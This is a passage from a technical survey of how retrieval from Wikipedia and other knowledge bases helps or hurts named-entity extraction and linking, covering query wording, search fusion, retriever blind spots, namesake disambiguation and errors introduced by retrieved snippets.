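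A better measure of uncertainty can reduce the number of calls. Another version of LinkNER runs the small model several times with random parts switched off and averages the uncertainty of its predictions. On WNUT'17, it forwarded only 14% of the names and raised F1 from 49.1 to 66.7. Forwarding more names can lower F1. On CoNLL-2003, F1 was highest at a threshold of 0.4 and fell at lower thresholds, which send more names to GPT-3.5.

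LinkNER relies on knowledge GPT-3.5 learned in training, not on an encyclopedia. A Wikipedia lookup could take GPT-3.5's place, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not test one. *UnCo*, by Tang, Yang and colleagues, also uses uncertainty to divide work between small and large models, but for names in text that comes with images. In any such design, a confident mistake never triggers a lookup, as when the small model labels "Amazon" a company with high confidence in a sentence about the river.

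### Can a language model tell when it needs to search?

A general model with a search tool usually decides for itself when to search. To do this, it has to detect when it lacks a fact or will fail to recall one it has learned.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested these two failures separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the fact and had it complete the passage. To test recall, they asked four questions about the fact without that text. Two followed the direction of the original text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?), and the model had to get all four right.

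GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are about a year old, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered directly and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited fifth of the pages, but 63.3% of those from the least-visited fifth.

Whether a model saw a page in training is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs to search. Models often recalled facts when given the original text (median length 100 words) that they did not recall when given only a question. A four-word headline provides even less context than a question, so a snippet may help even with a name that the model has seen many times. Calderon and colleagues add that a model has to detect when direct recall will fail before it can choose to do more work.

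Failed recall is harmful mainly when a model doesn't notice it and guesses, as many do. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model is more accurate on the same test. A model that knows more facts is therefore not necessarily better at declining to answer. Because the rate varies so much among strong models, a developer should measure it for the model in use.

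A model with a search tool may decline to answer a question without searching first. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models a search tool and 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about general knowledge and half about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on just 39 of 191 news questions. It got 38 of those 39 right, but on 90 other news questions it answered that it lacked the information and did not search.

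Even the two selective models relied partly on how a question was worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by the share of news questions on which it acted on the gap in its knowledge, minus the share on which it ignored the gap. For GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, this score was about 0.84 on questions with a cue and 0.57 on questions without one. The models are small and no longer current, and each answered every question only once. But this dependence is a concern for extraction, because a text like "köpings is rate" has no word that marks it as recent or obscure.

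Models can also search too much. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that searching improves answers to answerable questions but makes models less likely to decline unanswerable ones, and that reasoning models do more unnecessary searching. In extraction, the equivalent of an unanswerable question is a name with no Wikipedia entry. A search for that name may still return a plausible page. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) finds that models overuse tools even when the tools are relevant to the task, and proposes judging each call by whether it was necessary, helped, and justified the resources it used.

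Developers can also base the decision to retrieve on something other than the model's own judgment. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists several triggers, including the entity's popularity, signals from inside the model, and special tokens that a model learns to produce when it needs a passage. Popularity is easy to look up but hard to use with ambiguous names. Every sense of "Amazon" is popular, for example, so popularity doesn't show which one a sentence refers to.

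### Seven ways to word one lookup

Suppose a system must identify "Williams" in the invented sentence "Williams conducted the Boston Pops on Tuesday". The right answer is John Williams, the film composer, who led that orchestra for many years. The next table compares seven ways to word the query. Title search means matching the query against the titles and redirects of Wikipedia articles. The entries are expected results based on how each kind of search works, since no published experiment seems to have compared all seven on extraction.

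| Form of query | Example | Keyword search | Dense search | Title search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | Williams conducted the Boston Pops on Tuesday | Pages on the orchestra and its concerts | Pages on the orchestra's conductors, perhaps the wrong one | Nothing |
| Bare mention | Williams | Pages on any Williams | Pages on any Williams | A list of people and things called Williams |
| Mention with context words | Williams conductor Boston Pops | The composer, but fewer pages that say "led" | The composer, or another conductor of the orchestra | Nothing |
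| Question template | Who is Williams? | Much the same as the bare mention | Introductions to various people called Williams | Nothing |
| Relation paraphrases | Williams, with "studied at" or "alma mater" | Passages on where any Williams studied | Little more than one wording would find | Nothing |
| Hypothetical answer | John Williams is an American composer who led the Boston Pops | The composer, if the guess is right | The opening of the composer's article, if the guess is right | Nothing, unless a program extracts "John Williams" |
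| Chain of queries | Boston Pops, then John Williams | The orchestra, then the composer among others | The orchestra, then the composer among others | The orchestra's article, then an article or list for "John Williams" |

Using the whole sentence as the query requires no earlier analysis and keeps all the context, but it also includes words like "Tuesday" that have nothing to do with Williams. These words do limited harm in keyword search, which gives a rare word such as "Pops" much more weight than a common one. Dense search turns the sentence into a single vector, so it may return a page about the right subject but the wrong person.

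A bare mention is the best query for title search and the worst for the other two kinds of search. A title search for "Williams" returns a list of every Williams that Wikipedia's editors chose to include. An entity linker needs this shortlist and can then use the sentence containing the mention to choose from it. A question template suits dense retrievers trained on questions, but if the name is the only detail in it, as in IRRA's, the question is as ambiguous as the name itself.

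Relation paraphrases, as in RC-RAG, help to complete a triple such as (John Williams, educated at, ?). The system should first identify which John Williams is meant, because the paraphrases don't help with that.

Some systems have a language model write a hypothetical answer, then use that text as the query. HyDE generates several such passages and averages their vectors. A made-up introduction to John Williams resembles the real one more than a question does, so dense search can match them even if the made-up version contains a wrong date. A wrong identity is more harmful, because if the model confuses Williams with Robbie Williams, the search may return an accurate article about the wrong person.

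A system can use a series of queries to find information the sentence leaves out. For example, the first query can retrieve the article on the Boston Pops, which gives the full names of its conductors, and the second can use one of those names. Each step adds a search and usually a model call, and an error in the first step affects every later step.

*HYPER* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these forms on medical multiple-choice questions. Every method could give the answering model at most 15 passages. The table shows average accuracy over four small and medium-sized models, and how often a separate model judged that the passages helped to reach the right answer.

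| Query | MedQA accuracy | MedQA passages useful | MMLU-Med accuracy | MMLU-Med passages useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 71.0 | – | 78.6 | – |
| The question itself | 69.1 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 48.7 |
| One rewritten query | 71.9 | 65.7 | 79.0 | 56.6 |
| Several paraphrases | 70.7 | 56.1 | 78.2 | 55.3 |
| Hypothetical passages (HyDE) | 70.4 | 53.4 | 79.1 | 44.9 |
| HYPER | 75.0 | 82.1 | 81.1 | 70.3 |

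Searching with the question itself gave worse results than not searching. HYPER first has the model guess an answer, then writes one query for evidence that would support the guess, one for facts that separate the leading options, and one about the main clues in the question. The model that answers the question never receives the guess. In the Williams example, the second query might be "John Williams composer or guitarist", because a classical guitarist is also named John Williams.

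HYPER takes two extra model calls per question. On MedQA, the share of useful passages rose with model size, from 73.4% with 3 billion parameters to 89.8% with 30 billion. Larger models probably guess the right answer more often, and support for an answer is easier to find when the answer is already in the query. The gain may therefore be smaller for names the model knows nothing about. The questions come with a list of possible answers, so the closest extraction task is choosing from a linker's shortlist.

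### Merging the results of two searches

Because keyword and dense search miss different pages, many systems run both. Knafou, Mottin and colleagues (2026), in *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*, do this for questions about films. Their keyword index serves questions that name an entity, and their dense index serves those that only describe one. The two scores are on different scales, so adding them would make little sense.

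Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this by using only the positions in each list. A passage *d* receives

$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_{\text{lists}}\frac{1}{k+\text{rank}(d)}$$

where *k* is a constant, often 60, and a list that does not contain the passage adds nothing. Suppose passage A, about another Williams, comes first in the keyword search and tenth in the dense search. Passage B, about the composer, comes third in both.

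| Constant | Score of A | Score of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0 | 1/1 + 1/10 = 1.100 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.667 | A |
| *k* = 60 | 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 | B |

With a constant of 0, first place counts twice as much as second, so one very high ranking decides the outcome. With a constant of 60, first place counts less than 2% more than second, so agreement between the lists matters more.

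This preference for agreement can hurt searches for rare names when only keyword search can match them. A passage that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/(*k* + 1). A passage at position *r* in both lists scores 2/(*k* + *r*), which is higher whenever *r* is less than *k* + 2. With *k* = 60, any passage in the top 61 of both lists ranks above one that only keyword search found, even in first place. The right article may therefore end up below mediocre ones. A smaller constant, or a separate place for exact title matches, would protect it.

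Knafou and colleagues used another model to compare the top results in the merged list with the query. They also had a language model add missing names to the passages in their index, because an article often gives a name once and then says "she" or "the film", which leaves many passages without the name that a query would contain. This step produced just under half of the name labels in the index.

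### Searching for a name before finding it

Most of the query forms in the Williams table assume that the system has already picked out "Williams". In NER, however, finding names is the task itself. This is the bootstrapping problem, where the system needs the name to run the search that should help find it. If an extractor takes "köpings" instead of "köpings is" from the query "köpings is rate", a title search returns the town of Köping. The article is accurate, but it appears to confirm the wrong label.

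KB-NER's second search and garNER's summaries both worked well when given the correct names. With predicted names, the second search lowered scores in Hindi and Bangla, and the summaries barely helped. LinkNER is similarly limited because GPT-3.5 chooses a type for the stretch of words it receives, so it cannot correct where the name starts or ends.

A system can avoid the problem by searching with the whole sentence first, as KB-NER does, or by looking up every short sequence of words in a table of article titles. A ten-word sentence has 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34 sequences of up to four words, which a system can look up in a local table almost instantly. This would find "köpings is" if Wikipedia had a title or redirect with that spelling. It would also find many ordinary words and phrases that happen to be titles, such as "inside out", so a later step would have to discard most of the matches.

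An extractor can also keep more than one reading of a text. *Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Conformal Prediction* notes that most extractors return a single labelling with no measure of uncertainty, which lets errors spread to later steps. Its method returns a set of labellings that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a given frequency, for example at least 90% of the time. A system could then search for the names in each labelling, including both "köpings" and "köpings is", and use the retrieved text to help choose between them. The number of queries grows with the number of plausible readings.

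### Training a model to write queries

A developer can also train a model to write better queries. In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model of only 3 billion parameters to do this without examples of good queries. The model reads a question, reasons about it, and writes a query. A program runs the search, and training reinforces queries that retrieve the right documents.

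On questions that people had typed into Google, the top result of a keyword search contained the answer 21.9% of the time with the original question and 35.5% with the trained model's query. GPT-4o's queries reached 35.8% without special training. On PubMed, a database of medical papers, the trained model's queries raised the share of relevant papers that appeared in the top 3,000 results from 10.4% to 65.1%, compared with less than 20% for GPT-4o. PubMed accepts structured queries with operators such as AND and OR, and the model could learn to use them by trial and error.

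The gains were much smaller with dense search. The next table uses NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Test | Keyword, original | Keyword, trained query | Dense, original | Dense, trained query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 44.2 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 84.1 |
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | 61.1 | 63.1 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
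| SciFact (scientific claims) | 57.3 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and health) | 14.7 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

On three of these tests, dense search with the original wording did better than keyword search with the trained query. Jiang and colleagues think rewriting added little on FEVER and HotpotQA because the dense retriever had already been trained on those datasets. A system that uses dense search may therefore gain more from a better retriever than from a query writer. A query writer looks more promising for a system tied to an existing keyword engine, such as a company's document search.

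The query writer adds one model call to each search, and the call includes the reasoning. Without the reasoning, the trained model's score on the Google questions fell from 35.5% to 26.9%. Some of the gain may also come from the model putting an answer it learned in training into the query, which would not help with unfamiliar names.

Rewards can also depend on the final answer. *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025) describes a model that writes several versions of each query and learns from a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer, plus 0.2 for following the required format. For extraction, the same approach could use the F1 score of the resulting labels as the query writer's reward.

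### Agents that search again and again

A search agent reads its results and decides what to look for next, often over many rounds. In *QREF*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 300 attempts by the agent WebSailor-32B to answer difficult web-research questions. The agent usually sent several queries at a time, and 47% of these batches had at least one fault. Some left out a detail the agent had already worked out, some were too vague, and some repeated one query in slightly different words. Other agents also repeat queries. Knafou and colleagues cite a study in which 32% of steps nearly duplicated the previous query.

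WebSailor answered 11 of 41 questions correctly when none of its batches had a fault, and 16 of 259 when at least one did. The comparison exaggerates the effect of bad queries, because hard questions lead to longer searches, which have more chances to include a fault.

A stronger test is to improve the queries and leave the agent unchanged. QREF adds a small model that rewrites each batch of queries and a filter that removes unhelpful results. Across four sets of questions, the average relative gain in first-attempt accuracy was 34% with WebSailor and 11% with a second agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. Training the rewriter took about seven hours on eight GPUs and about 100,000 searches.

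The running cost is larger. In the 300 attempts, WebSailor sent an average of 6.6 batches per question with 3.8 queries in each. QREF rewrites each batch once and filters the results of each query separately. At that rate it would add about 32 model calls per question:

$$6.6 \times (1 + 3.8) \approx 32$$

A well-organised collection can reduce the need to search. In *Follow the Entities*, Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues (2026) build something like a private Wikipedia from a company's documents. A program finds the people, projects and products that appear in more than one document, merges their different names, and writes a page for each with links to the documents. An agent reading one document can then follow an entity's links to the others. With four GPT models, answers scored 6.4 to 11.7 points higher than when the agent searched the raw files, and the agent read 34% to 57% fewer tokens.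 These savings do not count the processing needed to build the pages, which can be shared across many later questions. Building the pages is itself an extraction task, and a wrong merge would send later searches that use the page to the wrong documents.

### Why extraction may need a different policy

A question normally states what information is missing, but a sentence given to an extraction system does not. The question "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" already contains most of a good query. The sentence "Williams conducted the Boston Pops on Tuesday" doesn't indicate whether the system needs to know who Williams is or only has to label him as a person. That depends on the required output. If the system uses CoNLL's four entity types, the sentence alone is enough to label Williams. The system would have more reason to search if the types separated artists from other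 people, and it would have to search if it needed to link him to Wikidata. A trained query writer for extraction would therefore need the list of types or relations as part of its input.

Extraction can also require many more model calls than answering a single question. A person may accept 32 extra calls for one difficult question, but a document with 100 names would need 3,200 if every name required a similar search. KB-NER searches its local index without any model calls to write queries. For large collections, it is probably better to run a simple lookup for every sentence and use the longer search only for the few doubtful names. LinkNER's results on news support limiting the longer search in this way, since its small model gave uncertain predictions for only about 3% of the names.

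## Why does the search miss the right page or return the wrong one?

A search can fail to supply what an extractor needs in four ways, and each has a different remedy. Most of the examples below are invented.

| What goes wrong | Example | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article exists | A shopkeeper in an old newspaper | Search other articles for the name, and allow the answer "none" | Models often pick a wrong page anyway |
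| The article exists but ranks too low | A search for "Williams conducted the Boston Pops" puts pages about concerts above the composer's article | Fetch articles by title, or keep more results | Longer prompts |
| The name leads to a disambiguation page or a more famous namesake | A question about Abe Lincoln the trombonist returns the president | Compare every candidate with the sentence | A check for each candidate |
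| The article is right but the fact is further down | The opening of a footballer's article leaves out his school | Search the whole article | A larger index and more irrelevant passages |

### Names with no article

When a name has no article, a search usually still returns the closest match, and the extractor has to reject every result. Polat and colleagues measured how often models do this when the right article exists but is missing from the 16 results. With Wikipedia's own search, the right article was missing for 12.1% of names. GPT-5.4-mini answered "none" in only 29.3% of these cases, averaged over nine datasets. When it answered "none", it was right 70.9% of the time.

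A small model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples detected more of the missing pages (55.9%, using BM25), but only 56.1% of its "none" answers were right. A developer therefore has to choose between accepting wrong pages and rejecting right ones. The test leaves out names that have no article. Those may be easier to reject if every search result is unrelated, but probably not if a namesake fits the sentence.

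A new entity's article may exist on the live Wikipedia site but not in the copy that a system searches. Querying the live site solves this, but it requires a network request for each name, and the results change as editors work. If nobody has written the article yet, a system can retrieve passages from other articles, as RAED does. Even so, the right entry was missing from RAED's top 64 candidates for roughly half of the mentions of new entities.

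Small Wikipedias have the same problem on a larger scale. The Hindi and Bangla editions each have only a few percent as many articles as the English one. A system can search the English edition instead, as García-Ferrero and colleagues' system did, but it must first match names across scripts, and a village or local politician may have an article only in the local language. Wikidata can fill some of the gaps, as it did for U-RaNER in Chinese.

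### Articles that rank too low

Keyword search handles rare names well if they are unambiguous. Polat and colleagues found that Wikipedia's search ranked the right page first 96.3% of the time on a set of little-known entities with mostly unique names.

*Can a Frozen Pretrained Language Model be used for Zero-shot Neural Retrieval* (2023) reports that Contriever, a dense retriever trained without labelled examples, did worse than BM25 on simple questions about entities. Dense retrievers compare meanings, so they can place a rare name close to many similar ones.

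Keyword search fails when the text and the knowledge base use different wording. *DBLPLink 2.0* (2025) describes a system that links names in questions to entries in DBLP, a database of computer science publications. A model picks out the names, and a keyword search looks for entries with matching labels. The search returned relevant candidates in only 62% of cases, though some of the failures may have come from the model picking out the wrong words.

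A system can avoid ranking by fetching articles by name. *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (2024) describes a method that fetches the Wikipedia articles for the main entities in a question and keeps the first 100 words of each. The method doesn't have to load an index of 21 million passages, but it depends on getting the name right.

Another option is to train the retriever. Tan and colleagues did this for one of U-RaNER's searches, using the labelled names in the MultiCoNER data. They paired each name with an article by loosely matching it to article titles. Training this way requires labelled data, and matching on the title alone can pair a name with an article about something else with the same name.

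### How ARGUS measures blind spots

In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied "blind spots", entities that dense retrievers seldom return even for related queries. They sampled 7 million Wikidata entities and kept those with an English Wikipedia article and a Wikidata link to at least one other entity with an article.

The queries come from these links. For example, Wikidata links St. Martin's Church to Romanesque architecture, so a search for Romanesque architecture should return the church. The retriever turns the opening paragraph of the article on Romanesque architecture into a vector, because a label alone may be ambiguous. It then ranks 800 candidates by how close their vectors are to the query's. The candidates are the church and 799 random entities with no direct Wikidata link to Romanesque architecture. The search counts as a hit if the church is among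 the first *k* results.

The retrieval probability score of an entity *x* is the share of its queries that produce a hit:

$$\text{RPS}_k(x)\approx\frac{1}{|T_x|}\sum_{t\in T_x}\text{Hit}_k(x,t)$$

Here *T*ₓ is the set of entities linked to *x*, and Hit is 1 if *x* is among the top *k* results for the query *t*, and 0 otherwise. If *x* is linked to five entities and appears in the top *k* for only one of them, it scores 0.2.

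With 50 places among 800 candidates, Contriever's average score was about 0.11. A random ranking would put the entity in the top 50 in

$$\frac{50}{800}=6.25\%$$

of cases, so Contriever found the entity less than twice as often as chance.

The queries do not name the entity they are supposed to find, and many are only loosely related to it, so this result does not mean that a search by name fails nine times out of ten. Taghavi and colleagues accept any kind of Wikidata link, so a person's country could be a query for that person, though few people who search for a country want one particular citizen. Their way of building vectors may also lower the scores. When a retriever produces a vector for each token, they average only the vectors for the entity's name, while Contriever normally averages those for the whole passage.

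In other ways the test is easier than a real search, because it covers only 800 articles, while Wikipedia has millions, many of them describing similar churches. The score is therefore more useful for comparing retrievers than for estimating how often a lookup will fail. The closest case in extraction is a text that describes something without naming it.

### Predicting and repairing blind spots

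Taghavi and colleagues also trained small models to predict an entity's score from its vector, so a developer can find likely blind spots before running any queries. Each of the eight retrievers needs its own model. The correlation between predicted and measured scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, so the predictions account for about 41% to 61% of the variation.

For Contriever, the predictor placed 79.5% of entities in the correct band (low, middle or high). But the average score is 0.11 and the low band covers scores below 0.33, so at least about two thirds of entities must be in the low band. Always answering "low" would be right at least that often.

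The remedy, ARGUS, adds explanations to a document collection before indexing it. A tagger finds the names in each document, and the predictor scores them. For each name with a predicted score below 0.3, ARGUS runs a BM25 search over the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and takes the top two. It appends each paragraph to a separate copy of the document and indexes the copies alongside the original. In a second version, a language model writes one new copy of the document with a short explanation after each low-scoring name.

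Taghavi and colleagues tested ARGUS on three collections in which finding the right document takes reasoning or background knowledge. Appending paragraphs raised the average NDCG@5, the ranking score for the first five results, by 3.4 points, from about 13.5 to 16.9, with gains of 1.6 to 6.1 points on the individual collections. The version written by a language model gained about half as much.

Unlike the extraction experiments, the study includes a control with random paragraphs. In a test of the retriever BGE-M3 on three subjects from the BRIGHT collection, random Wikipedia paragraphs raised the score from 10.43 to 10.92, while ARGUS raised it to 13.93. Most of the gain therefore comes from the content of the added text.

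It is less clear that choosing names by their predicted score helps. The paper reports a score of 12.63 for explaining every name in one comparison and 13.31 in another, although the setting appears to be the same. With BGE-M3, ARGUS flagged 95% of the names in BRIGHT, so explaining only those names should give nearly the same result as explaining all of them.

Flagging so many names also makes the index much larger. BRIGHT has about one name per document, and ARGUS adds two copies for each flagged name, so the index nearly triples:

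$$1+2\times0.96=2.92 \text{ entries per document}$$

ARGUS also looks up each flagged name by its wording alone, so it can add a paragraph about a different entity with the same name. It is likely to be more useful for a company's own documents than for Wikipedia, where the search index usually already contains the opening paragraphs.

### Disambiguation pages and famous namesakes

Many names match several Wikipedia articles. In *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) counted 316,500 disambiguation pages on Wikipedia and used them to build a test called ShadowLink. It has 904 names, each shared by a well-known entity and at least one lesser-known one. For example, "Michael Jordan" may be the basketball player or a scientist. Each entity comes with a short web passage that mentions it.

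The best of eight linkers reached an F1 of only 0.35 on the lesser-known entities. GENRE scored 0.26 on them but 0.93 on rare entities with mostly unique names, so the difficulty comes from being obscure and also having an ambiguous name. For 43.6% of the lesser-known entities, GENRE gave the same wrong answer whether the name appeared in the real passage or in sentences with no useful context. It had apparently learned a default meaning for the name and did not use the context to change it.

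Two people who took a similar test averaged 0.96 on lesser-known entities and 0.95 on well-known ones. *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022) takes this as a sign that only automated methods have the problem. However, the people chose between two entities, while the linkers could choose any. The people's scores also exclude 14 of the 91 passages, which at least one of them found unclear. The comparison therefore exaggerates the gap between people and linkers, but the people still did about equally well on both groups of entities.

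In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) tested whether a search returns the right article when the question makes clear who is meant. For "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?", the entity linker BLINK ranked the president first, his assassin second and the musician sixth. The next table gives percentages for questions about people who share a name. TF-IDF is a keyword method similar to BM25, DPR is Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever, and Bootleg is another entity linker.

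| Retriever | Famous person: right page first | Lesser-known person: right page first | Lesser-known person: a namesake ranked above the right page |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2 | 7.3 | 76.1 |
| DPR | 19.6 | 7.9 | 27.0 |
| BLINK | 40.5 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Bootleg | 77.1 | 59.1 | 28.7 |

TF-IDF and DPR fail about equally often on lesser-known people, but in different ways. TF-IDF usually ranks a namesake above the right page. DPR fails to put the right page first for 92.1% of these questions but ranks a namesake above it for only 27.0%. So for at least 65% of the questions, the wrong page that DPR ranks first isn't a namesake's. A step that chooses between namesakes would help TF-IDF much more than DPR, whose search often has to improve first.

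Polat and colleagues tested newer systems on ShadowLink. In the next table, the first three columns of figures cover lesser-known entities and the last covers famous ones. GPT-5.4-mini chose the final answer from 16 results.

| Search method | Right page first | Right page in top 16 | F1 after the model's choice | Famous entity: right page first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's search, name only | 6.4 | 82.5 | 59.7 | 35.2 |
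| BM25 with nearby words | 12.3 | 84.0 | 74.8 | 47.6 |
| Trained dense retriever | 66.3 | 95.4 | 83.8 | 66.3 |

Wikipedia's search receives only the name, so it returns the same list whichever entity the passage is about. If the famous and lesser-known groups contain the same 904 names, as in the original test, the first result was the famous entity for 35.2% of names and the lesser-known one for 6.4%. For the other 58.4%, it was another page, such as a disambiguation page or a third namesake. A system that keeps only the first result will therefore usually get the wrong page for names like these.

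Keeping 16 results and letting a model choose is an effective remedy, but the prompt then needs 16 descriptions for each name, or up to 48 sentences when each description has three. The quality of the list matters too. BM25 found the right page only slightly more often than Wikipedia's search, but the final F1 was 15 points higher with BM25. Polat and colleagues think this is because BM25 searched a curated list of entities, while Wikipedia's search often returned disambiguation pages and other unhelpful results. A program can filter out disambiguation pages or replace each one with the articles it lists.

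Even when the search returns the right page, the model may choose another, and a better search would not correct that error. In several news reports about football, "England" meant the national team, but GPT-5.4-mini chose the country even though the team was among the candidates.

ShadowLink makes these problems look more common than they are. It replaces full names with the part that several entities share, so "John Smith" and "Paul Smith" both become "Smith". Ordinary text often gives the full name at least once. Wikipedia's search put the right page first for 74.4% of names in news reports and 96.4% of names in Reddit posts.

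### Trying each meaning in the sentence

A system can also choose between namesakes without asking a large model. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ZoFia*, do this as part of a system that detects fake news. When Wikipedia returns several meanings for a name, ZoFia takes the sentence with the name and the sentences on either side. It replaces the name with the description of each candidate in turn, and a small model converts the original and every altered version into vectors. ZoFia picks the candidate whose version stays closest to the original:

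$$o^*=\arg\max_{o}\ \cos\left(v_{\text{original}},\,v_{\text{name replaced by } o}\right)$$

Replacing "Williams" in "Williams conducted the Boston Pops on Tuesday" with descriptions of two candidates would give one version that begins "An American composer and conductor conducted" and another that begins "An English singer conducted". The composer's version should be closer to the original because its description fits the rest of the sentence.

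This takes little compute. For the 22 articles that once shared the name John Williams, ZoFia would convert 23 short texts into vectors and make no calls to a large model. But the length or wording of a description can also change its vector, so a short description might be chosen over a more accurate one.

Wu and colleagues did not test the sense check separately. Removing Wikipedia retrieval altogether lowered F1 on celebrity news from 61.22 to 59.90 with DeepSeek-v3 and from 59.07 to 56.58 with Qwen3-32B. The sense check can account for only part of these small differences, and the task was judging news stories rather than extracting records from them.

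### Searching for an entity instead of a string

Once a system knows which entity a name refers to, it may need more passages about that entity, for example to complete a triple. Searching for the name misses passages that refer to the entity in other words. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labels entity mentions in English Wikipedia with Wikidata IDs, so a program can search for the ID instead.

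The labels come from three sources. Hyperlinks are the most reliable, but Wikipedia's guidelines recommend linking only the first mention in an article. An entity linker labels other names, which can be ambiguous. In an article about the American football player Josh Allen, for example, "Buffalo" can refer to his team, the Buffalo Bills, in one sentence and to the city in another. A coreference model connects phrases such as "the team" to the names they stand for.

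A search for the exact string "Buffalo, New York" misses passages that call the city "Buffalo", "the Queen City" or "his hometown", but a search for the city's ID finds them. Gottesman and colleagues compared search by ID with various string searches on 1,000 entities, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge up to 100 passages per entity from each method. Search by ID returned more correct passages for 66.3% to 80.4% of entities, depending on the string search it was compared with.

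Adding other names for each entity made string search worse. One of Buffalo's aliases in Wikidata is "City of Light", which is better known as a nickname for Paris. Further down the lists of results, at least 97% of the passages from the ID search were still correct, compared with 84% for exact names and 27% for a search that added aliases and ignored capital letters.

Labelling the text took eight H100 GPUs five days, and a system has to label new text as Wikipedia changes. Some of that work may be unnecessary, because leaving out the coreference labels made little difference to the comparison. However, the judge sometimes failed to resolve words like "his", so the test may understate how much those labels help.

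A system that searches by ID must still decide which entity "Buffalo" means in the text being processed. If it chose the wrong one, it would retrieve passages that are all about the same wrong entity.

### Facts below the opening paragraph

Many systems keep only the start of an article. KDR-Agent uses the opening section, and ZoFia uses the first three sentences of the summary. This works well when the system needs to know what kind of thing a name refers to. But the Wikipedia article criteria listed in *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) describe the opening as a concise overview whose emphasis should reflect the importance of the material, so someone's school or former employer will often appear only further down.

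Chen and colleagues' work on shared names gives an idea of how much this leaves out. They collected Wikidata facts, such as a musician's instrument or an athlete's team, and checked whether the value appeared in the first 350 tokens of the subject's article. It did for 5,942 of 17,079 facts about people (35%) and 13,804 of 22,219 facts about films, albums, companies and other things (62%). Three sentences are usually much shorter than 350 tokens, so they would contain even fewer of these facts.

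Even the full article may not contain some of the missing values, and a search for "trombone" could miss an opening that calls someone a "trombonist". The shares would also differ for other facts, because an opening usually gives a person's occupation but seldom every team they have played for.

The simplest remedy is to index every passage of each article. *Can a Frozen Pretrained Language Model be used for Zero-shot Neural Retrieval* describes a collection in which about 3.2 million articles yield 21 million passages, so a full index has about 6.5 times as many entries as one with only the opening passage of each article. A full index also gives the search more irrelevant passages to choose from, particularly for well-known names, as with the frequent facts in RC-RAG's test. Because later passages often leave out the name, each should carry the article's title, as in KB-NER's index.

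A system can avoid much of this noise by searching twice. It first uses the name and the sentence to choose the article, then searches only that article for the fact, using paraphrases of the relation as RC-RAG does. The second search takes little compute because one article has few passages, but it cannot correct the mistake if the first search chose the wrong article. If Wikidata records the fact, the system can look it up there without reading any article text.

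## What does a model do with a snippet that is irrelevant or contradicts the text?

A wrong snippet causes an error only if the model uses it, and the kind of error depends on what the snippet contains. The table shows four errors that retrieved text could cause when a system extracts names and relations from "Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in Bellevue".

| Error | Snippet | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|
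| Changed type | Article on the Amazon River | "Amazon" as a location |
| Shifted span | Article that calls the founder "Bezos" throughout | "Bezos" instead of "Jeff Bezos" |
| Added item | Article on Amazon, the company | (Amazon, headquarters, Seattle) |
| Dropped item | Article on the company that never mentions Bellevue | No entry for Bellevue |

The evidence is strongest for changed types. Retrieved text changed a correct label in garNER's film example, and Cai and colleagues attribute IRRA's loss of recall to the same error. The other three errors are plausible, but no study appears to have counted them separately with good and bad snippets.

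Such a study would also need a run without snippets, because models make similar errors without them. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, wrong entity types made up 38.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors without retrieval. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested GPT-5 and other models on ambiguous personal names. They tended to label people with place-like names as locations, and they often missed names that resemble mineral or bacteria names. *Text2KGBench* (2023) gives an example of an added item, in which a model extracted San Francisco as the setting of *American Born Chinese* from a sentence that says only that it is a graphic novel by Gene Luen Yang.

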